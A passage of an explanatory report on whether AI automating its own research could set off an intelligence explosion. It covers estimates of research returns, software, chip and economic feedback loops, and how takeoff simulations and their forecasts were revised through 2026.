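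The transition could still be fast if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) write in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can do the whole job, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If the research workforce grew a hundredfold and λ were 0.5, progress would immediately become ten times as fast. With r below 1, it would then slow down, but from a much higher speed. Forethought points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

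### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a later estimate by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of r = 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They adjusted for kinds of progress other than efficiency and counted only cognitive work as the input. Epoch AI's estimates for separate areas of AI range from 0.8 to 3.5.

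The range of r matters more than the central figure because, in the example above, ten doublings would take less than five months at r = 3.6 and about 41 years at r = 0.4. Forethought therefore gives only about even odds that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration, before allowing for regulation or conflict.

These estimates also come from a period when humans did nearly all the research. They show how quickly research has become harder for humans, and the forecast assumes that it will become harder for AI at the same rate. AI systems could do better by trying far more ideas than people have time for, or worse if the ideas that suit them run out early.

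Even a precise value of r would describe only the present, because r could later cross 1 in either direction. Forethought's paper on the dynamics therefore treats a measured value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and recommends also tracking how r is changing.

### Adding up the loops

AI improves through more than one feedback loop, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to combine them. They use elasticities. An elasticity shows by what percentage an output changes when one of its inputs rises by one percent. Their basic model has two loops:

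- Algorithmic efficiency affects the rate of further discovery directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find.
- Higher efficiency raises AI ability, and more able AI makes further discoveries faster. This is the core loop.

Growth speeds up when the elasticities, multiplied along each loop and then added across loops, total more than 1. Suppose one percent more efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 percent. It also raises AI ability by one percent, and each one percent gain in ability raises discovery by 0.5 percent. The core loop, which runs through AI ability, contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the total is 0.9 and growth slows down. If better AI systems raise the effect of ability on discovery from 0.5 to 0.7, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up.

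When the loops' contributions add up to more than 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning the growth rate keeps rising even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Epidemiologists similarly check whether the reproduction number exceeds 1 to tell whether an outbreak will grow. In the Jones case, the direct loop contributes 1−β and the core loop contributes λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

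In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct loop alone is well below 1, which is why steady growth has needed more and more researchers. AI differs because AI research produces systems that can also do the research.

This method does not require a theory of intelligence. An analyst needs only the elasticities, some of which a company could measure. The method also shows that automating all AI research is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, because the total could still be 1 or less.

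### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining scores from many benchmarks. Old and new systems rarely take all the same tests, so the method uses the tests that systems have in common to estimate each test's difficulty and each system's ability together. One point is a small step, equal to the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8.

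For their calculation they split the core loop into three quantities, whose product has to exceed 1:

- **Efficiency gained from research effort.** Effort here includes chips as well as people. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so one percent more effort has brought about one percent more efficiency. The value is 1.
- **Ability gained from efficiency.** Across existing systems, doubling the training compute goes with about 4.5 more points on the index, which corresponds to a value of 6.5. The calculation assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.
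- **Research effort gained from ability.** There is almost no direct evidence for this value, so the researchers worked out how large it would have to be.

The loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent, because 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

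Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is likely even lower, because the engineers probably overstated the gain and engineering is only part of research.

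The calculation is less reassuring than it looks, partly because 9 percent is an average over 16 points and the effect appears to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 percent per point, and the loop would already have passed the threshold.

The other is the assumed growth of algorithmic efficiency. The researchers used an estimate from 2024 that efficiency triples each year, but they list others from 1.5 to 10 times. If everything else in their formula stays the same, the threshold moves a long way:

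| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Rise in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 42 percent |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 18 percent |
| 3 times | Pretraining (the figure used) | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13 percent |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7 percent |

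Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. With the highest estimate, a 9 percent gain would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster lately than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

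The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is therefore plausible but fragile. The companies could strengthen it by publishing the training compute of their recent models and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask for both disclosures, and neither requires a company to reveal how its models work.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

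AI could become very good at improving algorithms without improving as fast at everything else, and a single score for ability would not show the difference. The core feedback loop needs only the ability to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities that help with AI research narrow, and those that matter to the wider economy broad. In a narrow acceleration, AI companies find better algorithms at a rising rate while the effect on medicine, law or construction grows much more slowly.

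Whether broad abilities also accelerate depends on how much each further gain in efficiency improves them. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency improves an AI's legal advice a great deal, the next a little, and later ones hardly at all, because the AI lacks examples of good advice to learn from. Algorithmic progress could then keep accelerating without much effect on legal work. In practice, the division between abilities that accelerate and those that don't would be less sharp. Abilities would probably accelerate together wherever a computer can easily check the answers, as in software, mathematics and games, and discoveries made there could help other fields. For instance, a method for learning from very few examples would help in fields where examples are scarce.

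In *AI 2027*, AI becomes superhuman at research and then, within months, at almost everything else. The second step needs its own argument, because evidence that AI speeds up AI research does not show that AI would soon surpass humans in other fields.

Acceleration can also be real but temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and describe two ways for it to end.

A feedback loop can stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a system takes two steps, each using half the compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. A tenfold improvement in that step raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and even an infinite improvement would only double it. To go further, AI would have to improve the other step too.

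The other is a low limit on possible improvement. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, better programs can at most double the speed of those calculations. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

AI tends to help most where results are easy to check, so a temporary speedup is likely to come early and could look like the start of self-sustaining acceleration. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know which parts of the work are improving and how much further each can improve.

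### Chips, factories and revenue

If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, other loops may make up the difference. Forethought's paper on the three types distinguishes a loop in software, one in chip technology and one in chip production. It compares them by effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. All its figures are very rough:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
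|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new system | 50 percent | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies that design chips and make the tools for producing them | Many months to introduce a new design and produce enough chips | 65 percent | A millionfold |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80 percent | A hundred thousandfold with energy captured on Earth |

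The feedback loop in software research would probably start first, followed by the loops in chip research and chip production. AI companies have their own data on how software research is done, and all of the work happens on computers. Chip research relies on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and it requires physical experiments. Chip production needs capable robots, which have developed slowly.

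Each loop would keep running when the next began, so there are three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop. An AI-technology explosion adds better chips, and a full-stack explosion also adds robots that build chip factories. Forethought estimates a 75 percent chance that an AI-technology explosion would accelerate and a 90 percent chance that a full-stack explosion would. These estimates assume that AI has automated the relevant work and that regulation or conflict does not interfere.

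The hardware loops get higher odds because chip research has had much better returns than software research seems to have. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2011 while computing power per chip rose a millionfold. Investment doubled about four times and computing power about twenty, so each doubling of investment brought nearly five doublings of computing power. The future ratio would be lower, because AI would take over only the intellectual part of that investment and chips are closer to their physical limits than they were, but it could fall a long way and still exceed 1.

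The argument for chip production is even simpler. If robots can do all the work of making robots and factories, twice as many robots can make both twice as fast, as long as materials and energy last. Output then grows at a constant percentage rate. If the robots also improve their own design even slightly, that rate rises.

A fast transition could therefore happen in several ways. In what Forethought calls the gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip technology are not enough to sustain acceleration, so a full-stack explosion starts at roughly the pace of AI progress in the early 2020s and speeds up over the following years. In a bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly but stalls after about a thousandfold gain, and the slower hardware loops take over later. Finding that r is below 1 for software would rule out the initial software surge in the bumpy scenario, but no part of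 the gradual one.

The route also affects who holds power. A software explosion would favour whoever already owns the chips and the best algorithms, most likely a few American companies. A full-stack explosion would give more influence to countries with factories and plentiful energy, including China and the Gulf states.

The economic loop runs alongside all of these. Better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips and data, and these make AI better. This loop can run without algorithmic progress, because more compute improves AI even when the methods stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues add it to their condition as extra terms, so the total can exceed 1 even when the core loop alone falls short.

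This loop already operates within AI companies. 80,000 Hours reports that frontier companies' computing power has grown three to four times a year and their revenue four to five times. In the economy as a whole, the loop is hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies pay for most of their chips with investors' money, so the loop currently depends on investors' expectations of future revenue. If investors lost confidence, the loop could weaken even while AI kept improving.

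The economic loop is also slower than the software loop, because it depends on building data centres. 80,000 Hours finds that people who stress algorithms, often with backgrounds in computer science or philosophy, expect an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while people who stress chips and robots, often economists, expect an acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Both groups expect a feedback loop to transform the economy, but they disagree about which loop is strong enough.

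### What could slow the loop

#### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a product. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might be waiting for results most of the time.

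How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose that AI labour and experimental compute count equally, so that doubling both doubles research effort but doubling labour alone raises it by only 41 percent. If the number of chips is fixed, an r of 1.2 measured with both inputs growing becomes 0.6, and the loop cannot sustain itself. If labour and compute cannot replace each other at all, extra AI researchers add nothing once the chips are busy. (Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 counts only cognitive work as an input, so it already tries to allow for this.)

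In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the price of compute relative to labour to estimate how readily AI companies substitute one for the other. Their estimates conflict. How much compute limits progress depends largely on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If small tests are enough, better algorithms let researchers run more of them on the same chips, and the constraint loosens as AI improves. But if ideas have to be tried at full scale, testing them takes more compute with every generation. Eth and Davidson think the constraint is real but can be overcome, since algorithmic progress has made experiments more efficient in the past.

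Algorithmic progress seems to have been faster for large models than for small ones, which also supports the sceptics because it suggests that some new methods help only with more compute. In the extreme case, AI could discover excellent algorithms but gain little from them until someone built bigger data centres. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation in an appendix: researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing, and would have looked for different ones if it had not. To learn which explanation is right, someone would have to try to make progress with fixed compute, and no leading company has had a reason to do so.

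#### Training time

A new system cannot help with research until its developer has trained it. In the worked example with r = 1.2, the fourth doubling takes less than three months, about as long as a large training run. If no doubling could take less than three months, all ten would take about 32 months instead of 23.

This limit also rules out infinite growth. In the simple equation, any r above 1 makes efficiency infinite at a definite date, about 31 months from the start in the worked example. That result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the time per doubling shrinks towards zero.

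Forethought's paper on the dynamics proves that this is a general requirement. If each pass round the loop takes some minimum time, growth can be extraordinarily fast, but it can't reach infinity by any date. The paper suggests that growth would speed up while AI was replacing slow human steps, settle at a fast but constant percentage rate once the steps couldn't get any shorter, and then level off near some physical limit. It recommends that governments consider requiring companies to report how long each pass takes. A company knows how long its training runs last, so this would be easier to report than ability or research productivity.

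#### Data

AI companies have improved their systems partly by choosing better training text and writing exercises for them to practise on. Some researchers think that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering out poor text helps only once, but in fields where AI can check the answers, it might be able to write new exercises without limit, which would again favour narrow acceleration.

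#### Human judgement

If AI does nine tenths of a research project a thousand times faster, the project still takes about a tenth as long as before, because people do the rest at their old speed. The work left to people therefore limits the speedup. Research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, is usually expected to be part of that work. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. Its 2025 models did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. The comparison is the company's own and covers single decisions, not months of work on one problem, but it suggests that AI's research taste is improving along with its other abilities.

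#### Harder ideas

The equation includes this brake as β, and a single value for β assumes that ideas get harder to find at a steady rate. But AI may first make many easy improvements that people never had time for and then run into the same hard problems that people face. In that case, r would look high for a year or two and then fall.

Politics can slow the loops that need construction. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Such cancellations would barely affect a software explosion on existing chips, but would hold back the hardware and economic loops.

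### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam makes the most quantitative recent case for doubt. He argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

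Naam's figure implies a far weaker loop than Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent, which is less than a factor of two below the threshold of 15 percent. Most of that difference could come from assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, Naam's shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean that AI had raised research productivity by about 30 to 65 percent over the 16 index points, whereas Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, which would give a shortfall of about 3.5 to 7 times. Reasonable assumptions can therefore produce either Naam's figure or one close to the threshold.

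The economics blogger Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sets out the rest of Naam's case. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Diminishing returns mean that each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but, consistent with Naam's argument, that each unit of progress cost more than the one before. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

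Naam's point about acceleration has held up least well. In November 2026, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. This rebuts the claim that nothing has happened yet, but not the claim about the loop's strength. A loop with a total of 0.6 also speeds up progress while AI is taking over more of the work and the company is adding chips and staff. To show that the acceleration sustains itself, one would have to know that it would continue without the added chips and staff.

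The rising research effort needed for each unit of progress is also weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. It shows that β is above zero, which both sides accept, but acceleration depends on the size of β relative to λ. Ideas can get harder to find while growth accelerates, because r exceeds 1 whenever AI labour grows fast enough to compensate.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite case, without addressing Naam's calculation. Until the summer of 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He bases this on mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving some of the hardest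 open problems three years later. In his view, AI research has the same features that made this possible: results can be checked, many modest improvements can be found through persistence, and combining ideas from neighbouring fields helps.

The comparison is strongest for work such as making training code faster, where a test takes minutes. It is weaker for a new training method that can be evaluated only in a large and expensive run, because a mathematical proof does not require computing on that scale. Patel's argument therefore supports a narrow acceleration more strongly than it supports expert performance in every field, which also depends on how far gains in research carry over to work that cannot be checked automatically.

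Naam estimates how strong the loop was in September 2026, while Patel predicts how strong it will be once AI can do the whole job, so both could be right. AI contributed almost nothing to the research that led from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and a good deal to more recent models, so the loop's strength has been rising from close to zero. Naam's calculation is a good reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but a weaker reason to expect none in the next few years. The loop needs to be five times stronger, and it could get there quickly if each new generation of AI takes over work that the previous one could not do.

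## How simulations turn the loop into a speed and a date

How soon the loop could become five times stronger depends on how fast AI takes over research tasks and how much research speeds up as a result. A takeoff simulation calculates both by running the equation for AI progress forward in small steps. It also needs a rule for how much of the research AI can do at each level of ability.

### One cycle of a simulation

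The easiest simulation to follow is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), because it has only 8 parameters, the numbers that a modeller has to supply. Its author, Thomas Kwa, repeats this cycle:

1. Compute and human staff grow by amounts fixed in advance.
2. Effective compute (compute × efficiency), which stands for AI ability, rises, so AI can do a larger share f of research tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it.
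3. AI finishes its tasks so quickly that they cause no delay, and the staff concentrate on the rest. If AI does three quarters of the tasks, each remaining task gets four times as many people. Human labour L therefore counts as L/(1−f).
4. Efficiency improves at the rate (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β). A is efficiency, C is compute and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) measure how much extra labour and extra compute help.
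5. The higher efficiency raises effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

The table below shows the cycle in one-year steps, with α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7 and β = 0.6, all within Kwa's ranges. Each year, staff double and compute grows by a factor of 2.6. The figures are rough because the steps are so long.

| Start of | Share of tasks AI does | Speed-up of human labour | Efficiency gain during the year |
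|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 percent | 1.5 times | 5 times |
| 2027 | 58 percent | 2.4 times | 4.5 times |
| 2028 | 79 percent | 4.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 2029 | 91 percent | 11 times | 5.1 times |

AI's share of the work rises from a third to nine tenths in three years, yet efficiency improves at almost the same rate throughout. With α at 0.2, making labour seven and a half times as productive raises research output by only about half, and this gain is offset as new ideas get harder to find. Continued growth in compute and efficiency at present rates can therefore bring nearly complete automation without an intelligence explosion.

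Nobody knows the values of α, β and the rest, so modellers use Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from a range the modeller finds plausible, runs the simulation, records when each milestone is reached, and repeats this many times. If half the runs reach a milestone by 2032, its median date is 2032. The spread of dates reflects the modeller's uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that the equations are wrong, since every run uses the same ones.

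### Earlier models

The first forecasts of this kind compared computers with the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) kept the comparison with the brain and added the feedback loop. Davidson split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, then estimated the increase in effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20 percent of them to all of them. A smaller increase means a faster takeoff. Epoch AI programmed the model and put it online as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where readers could change the inputs.

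With Davidson's settings, the model gave a median date of 2040 for AGI. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), putting in the newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations stayed the same, so changing two growth rates moved the forecast by roughly a decade.

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model uses the same kind of compute requirement but adds the economic loop, which most takeoff simulations leave out. With its median settings, AGI arrives in 2034. Neither Epoch nor Davidson claims that their model accurately describes what happens after AI has automated all AI research.

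### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model to cover that later period too. The model has 33 parameters and follows AI through five milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** AI can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI can do all AI research, with judgement as good as the best human researcher's.
- **Superintelligent AI Researcher:** AI is ahead of the developer's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median one.
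- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last two require ability outside AI research, and the group calculates them only very roughly.

The group estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by using METR's time horizon rather than by comparing AI with the brain. The time horizon is the length of the tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The group extended the trend until it reached the length they thought an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo was unsure whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years.

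After coding, the modellers consider research taste. Faster coding helps less and less because experiments that are ready to run have to wait for chips, but better taste gets more from each experiment. They estimate how much more the best researchers learn per experiment than median ones (about four times, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's August 2026 estimates) and how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute. The faster AI's taste improves relative to the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the more likely an explosion becomes.

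The group then checks whether better taste alone could make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before, which is its version of the condition r > 1. With the median settings, each doubling would take 20 percent longer. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. In the other runs, growing compute can still lead to superintelligence, but more slowly.

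With Lifland's settings, AI went from Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year in 26 percent of runs and within three years in 43 percent. His own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research and factories. It makes sense that he raised the three-year figure more, since those feedback loops take time to start.

Simulations with earlier dates also tend to have faster takeoffs, partly because the group assumes that AI which learns coding quickly will also acquire research taste quickly. Kokotajlo doubts that earlier dates mean faster takeoffs, because if AI research takes longer to automate, developers will have accumulated far more chips by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

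### Faults in the *AI 2027* timelines model

The new model replaced one that the group had published alongside *AI 2027*. An outside critic found mistakes in the old model, and the group paid the critic $500 under its bounty programme. The critic also thought the model was too complicated. The group answered that it was important to make a best guess at how each relevant factor affected the forecast. One reader concluded that the technical details had been free parameters, numbers the modellers could set as they liked.

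The forecast date depends on the assumed shape of the trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Suppose the horizon is now one hour and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes equally long, the horizon reaches one month of work after 30 months and a hundred years of work after 70. If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the one before, it reaches those lengths after 22 and 34 months. It would pass every finite length within 40 months, so the modeller's choice of required length matters much less on this curve.

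An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which is a reason to expect some such curve but doesn't establish when it steepens. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

The group's own revision also found that the old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and that a programming error had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. With Lifland's median settings and an accelerating trend, correcting and extending the model delayed its forecast of a superhuman coder by about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from weaker early speed-ups, one from including compute for experiments in the model, one from slower growth in chips and staff, and one from changes to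 other estimates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

### Which inputs move the date

Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how far the result moves. In the AI Futures Model, METR found that a single parameter, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could shift the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa considered the time horizon too poorly defined to determine that parameter and built a simulation without it.

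His model also leaves out research taste and assumes that AI never does quite all the work. Even so, AI research passed 99 percent automation in late 2032 in the median run, and most runs had 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. The date depended most on β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and on how much extra effective compute AI needs to take over more tasks. Even at β = 0.9, near the top of his range, the median was 2034. The date moved past 2036 only when β was high and automation was slow.

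Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people slow it down. His sensitivity analysis is too narrow to support that. It varies the inputs that have ranges, but the current growth of algorithmic efficiency is fixed at five times a year, and Kwa himself lists the measurement of algorithmic progress among the two main uncertainties. In the worked example above, going from a third of the tasks to 99 percent takes a roughly 500,000-fold rise in effective compute. At constant growth rates, that would take about five years with efficiency growing 5 times a year, four years at 10 times, and nearly ten at 1.5 times. Published estimates cover that whole range. (A lower estimate would not have to delay automation by as much if it also meant that AI needed smaller gains to take over each task.)

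The AI Futures Model and METR's simulation agree fairly well on the early 2030s, and Kwa reasonably takes this as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions still hold in a simpler model. But the agreement doesn't make the date more likely to be right. Both models use Jones's equation, Kwa's compute figures after 2030 approximate those in the AI Futures Model, and he took many of his other values from existing models and from asking around. If algorithmic progress is harder to sustain than the field believes, both dates are too early for the same reason. Kwa also can't test his model well against the past, because AI did hardly any AI research before 2025.

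### How many years of progress fit into one

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden simulate how fast progress would be once AI could do all AI research, leaving aside when that would happen. The simulation has three main inputs: the immediate speed-up when AI takes over the research, the returns to further research (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate that software progress would immediately speed up to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. They based this on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific things that automated researchers could do better, and a simple economic model.

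The simulation gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under one year, and about a 20 percent chance for more than ten years. A "year of progress" here means the combined gains from better software and more compute in a normal year. If software supplies half of those gains, a steady eightfold speed-up in software progress would deliver four normal years' progress in one. Fitting three years into one therefore takes little or no further acceleration. Reaching ten takes a larger initial jump, or an r high enough to keep progress accelerating before software nears its limits.

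The two results are useful for planning because they distinguish a very fast transition from one too fast for almost any institution to keep up with. But both assume full automation, and the range for the first input alone spans a factor of 16.

### A year of revised forecasts

Forecasters using the same simulation can get quite different dates. In December 2025, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the remaining gap to Kokotajlo's intuition, which Lifland doesn't share, that extrapolating progress in coding agents leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028.

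The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August the group added two alternatives to the time horizon. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue growth. The other, which the group trusts most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

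Kokotajlo's estimates show how the uplift method works. He put current uplift at 2, meaning that AI added 1 times the engineers' normal speed. He expected the added part to double every five months and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The added part would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. But if current uplift is only 1.2, the wait is 33 months, and if the added part doubles every three and a half months, the wait is 15 months. Measuring AI's current contribution well would improve this forecast far more than defining the milestone better.

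All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had taken the sensible precaution of guessing the inputs before calculating the results. But he supplied all the guesses himself, and all three methods use the same model for everything else. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that its forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were no closer than before, and when a reader pointed this out, one of the forecasters agreed that it was worrying.

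The August update also added the time it takes to train a new model, which earlier versions of the simulations had ignored, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Brendan Halstead, a new contributor, thought the simulations might still be missing other delays of this kind, so he set a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of his.

Less than three months later, the model failed its first serious test. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, and the AI Futures Project calculated from this that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

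They then discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because this implied slower growth than in most of the remaining runs. Simpler extrapolations of research taste, uplift and the share of automated tasks gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

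The February date deserves little weight. It comes from the few runs that happened to fit the observed result, which was very unlikely under the model. If the model's equations are wrong, selecting among its runs will not correct them, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish what had gone wrong. One possible error is the December 2025 revision's assumption that AI would help less before it could do all the coding. That assumption pushed the dates about two years later, but METR's estimate suggests that AI is already helping a great deal.

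The simpler extrapolations are more persuasive because they avoid the parts of the model that failed. But they rely heavily on evidence about one company, including its own account of how much it has automated and its employees' estimates of their productivity. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, its contribution would be about 1.2 to 2.6 times. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account, the public version of METR's report omits most of the evidence METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions.

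The forecasts refer to different milestones, so the dates below are not directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| February 2026 | METR | More than 99 percent of AI research automated | Late 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
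| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

Erdil, an AI researcher, debated Kokotajlo in late November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Their headline dates make the disagreement look larger than it is, because a forecaster with a median of 2040 can still think a much earlier transition quite possible. Both thought even the lower probability called for a serious plan.

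## How tipping points are represented

Writers on AI often call the start of an intelligence explosion a tipping point, which suggests that a small push sets off a large change that is hard to undo. But AI research could pass a threshold and start to accelerate while people were still able to stop it.

### Two stable states

A stable state is one that a system returns to after a small disturbance. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a system crosses a tipping point when the stable state it was in disappears or loses its stability. The system's own dynamics then carry it to a different stable state.

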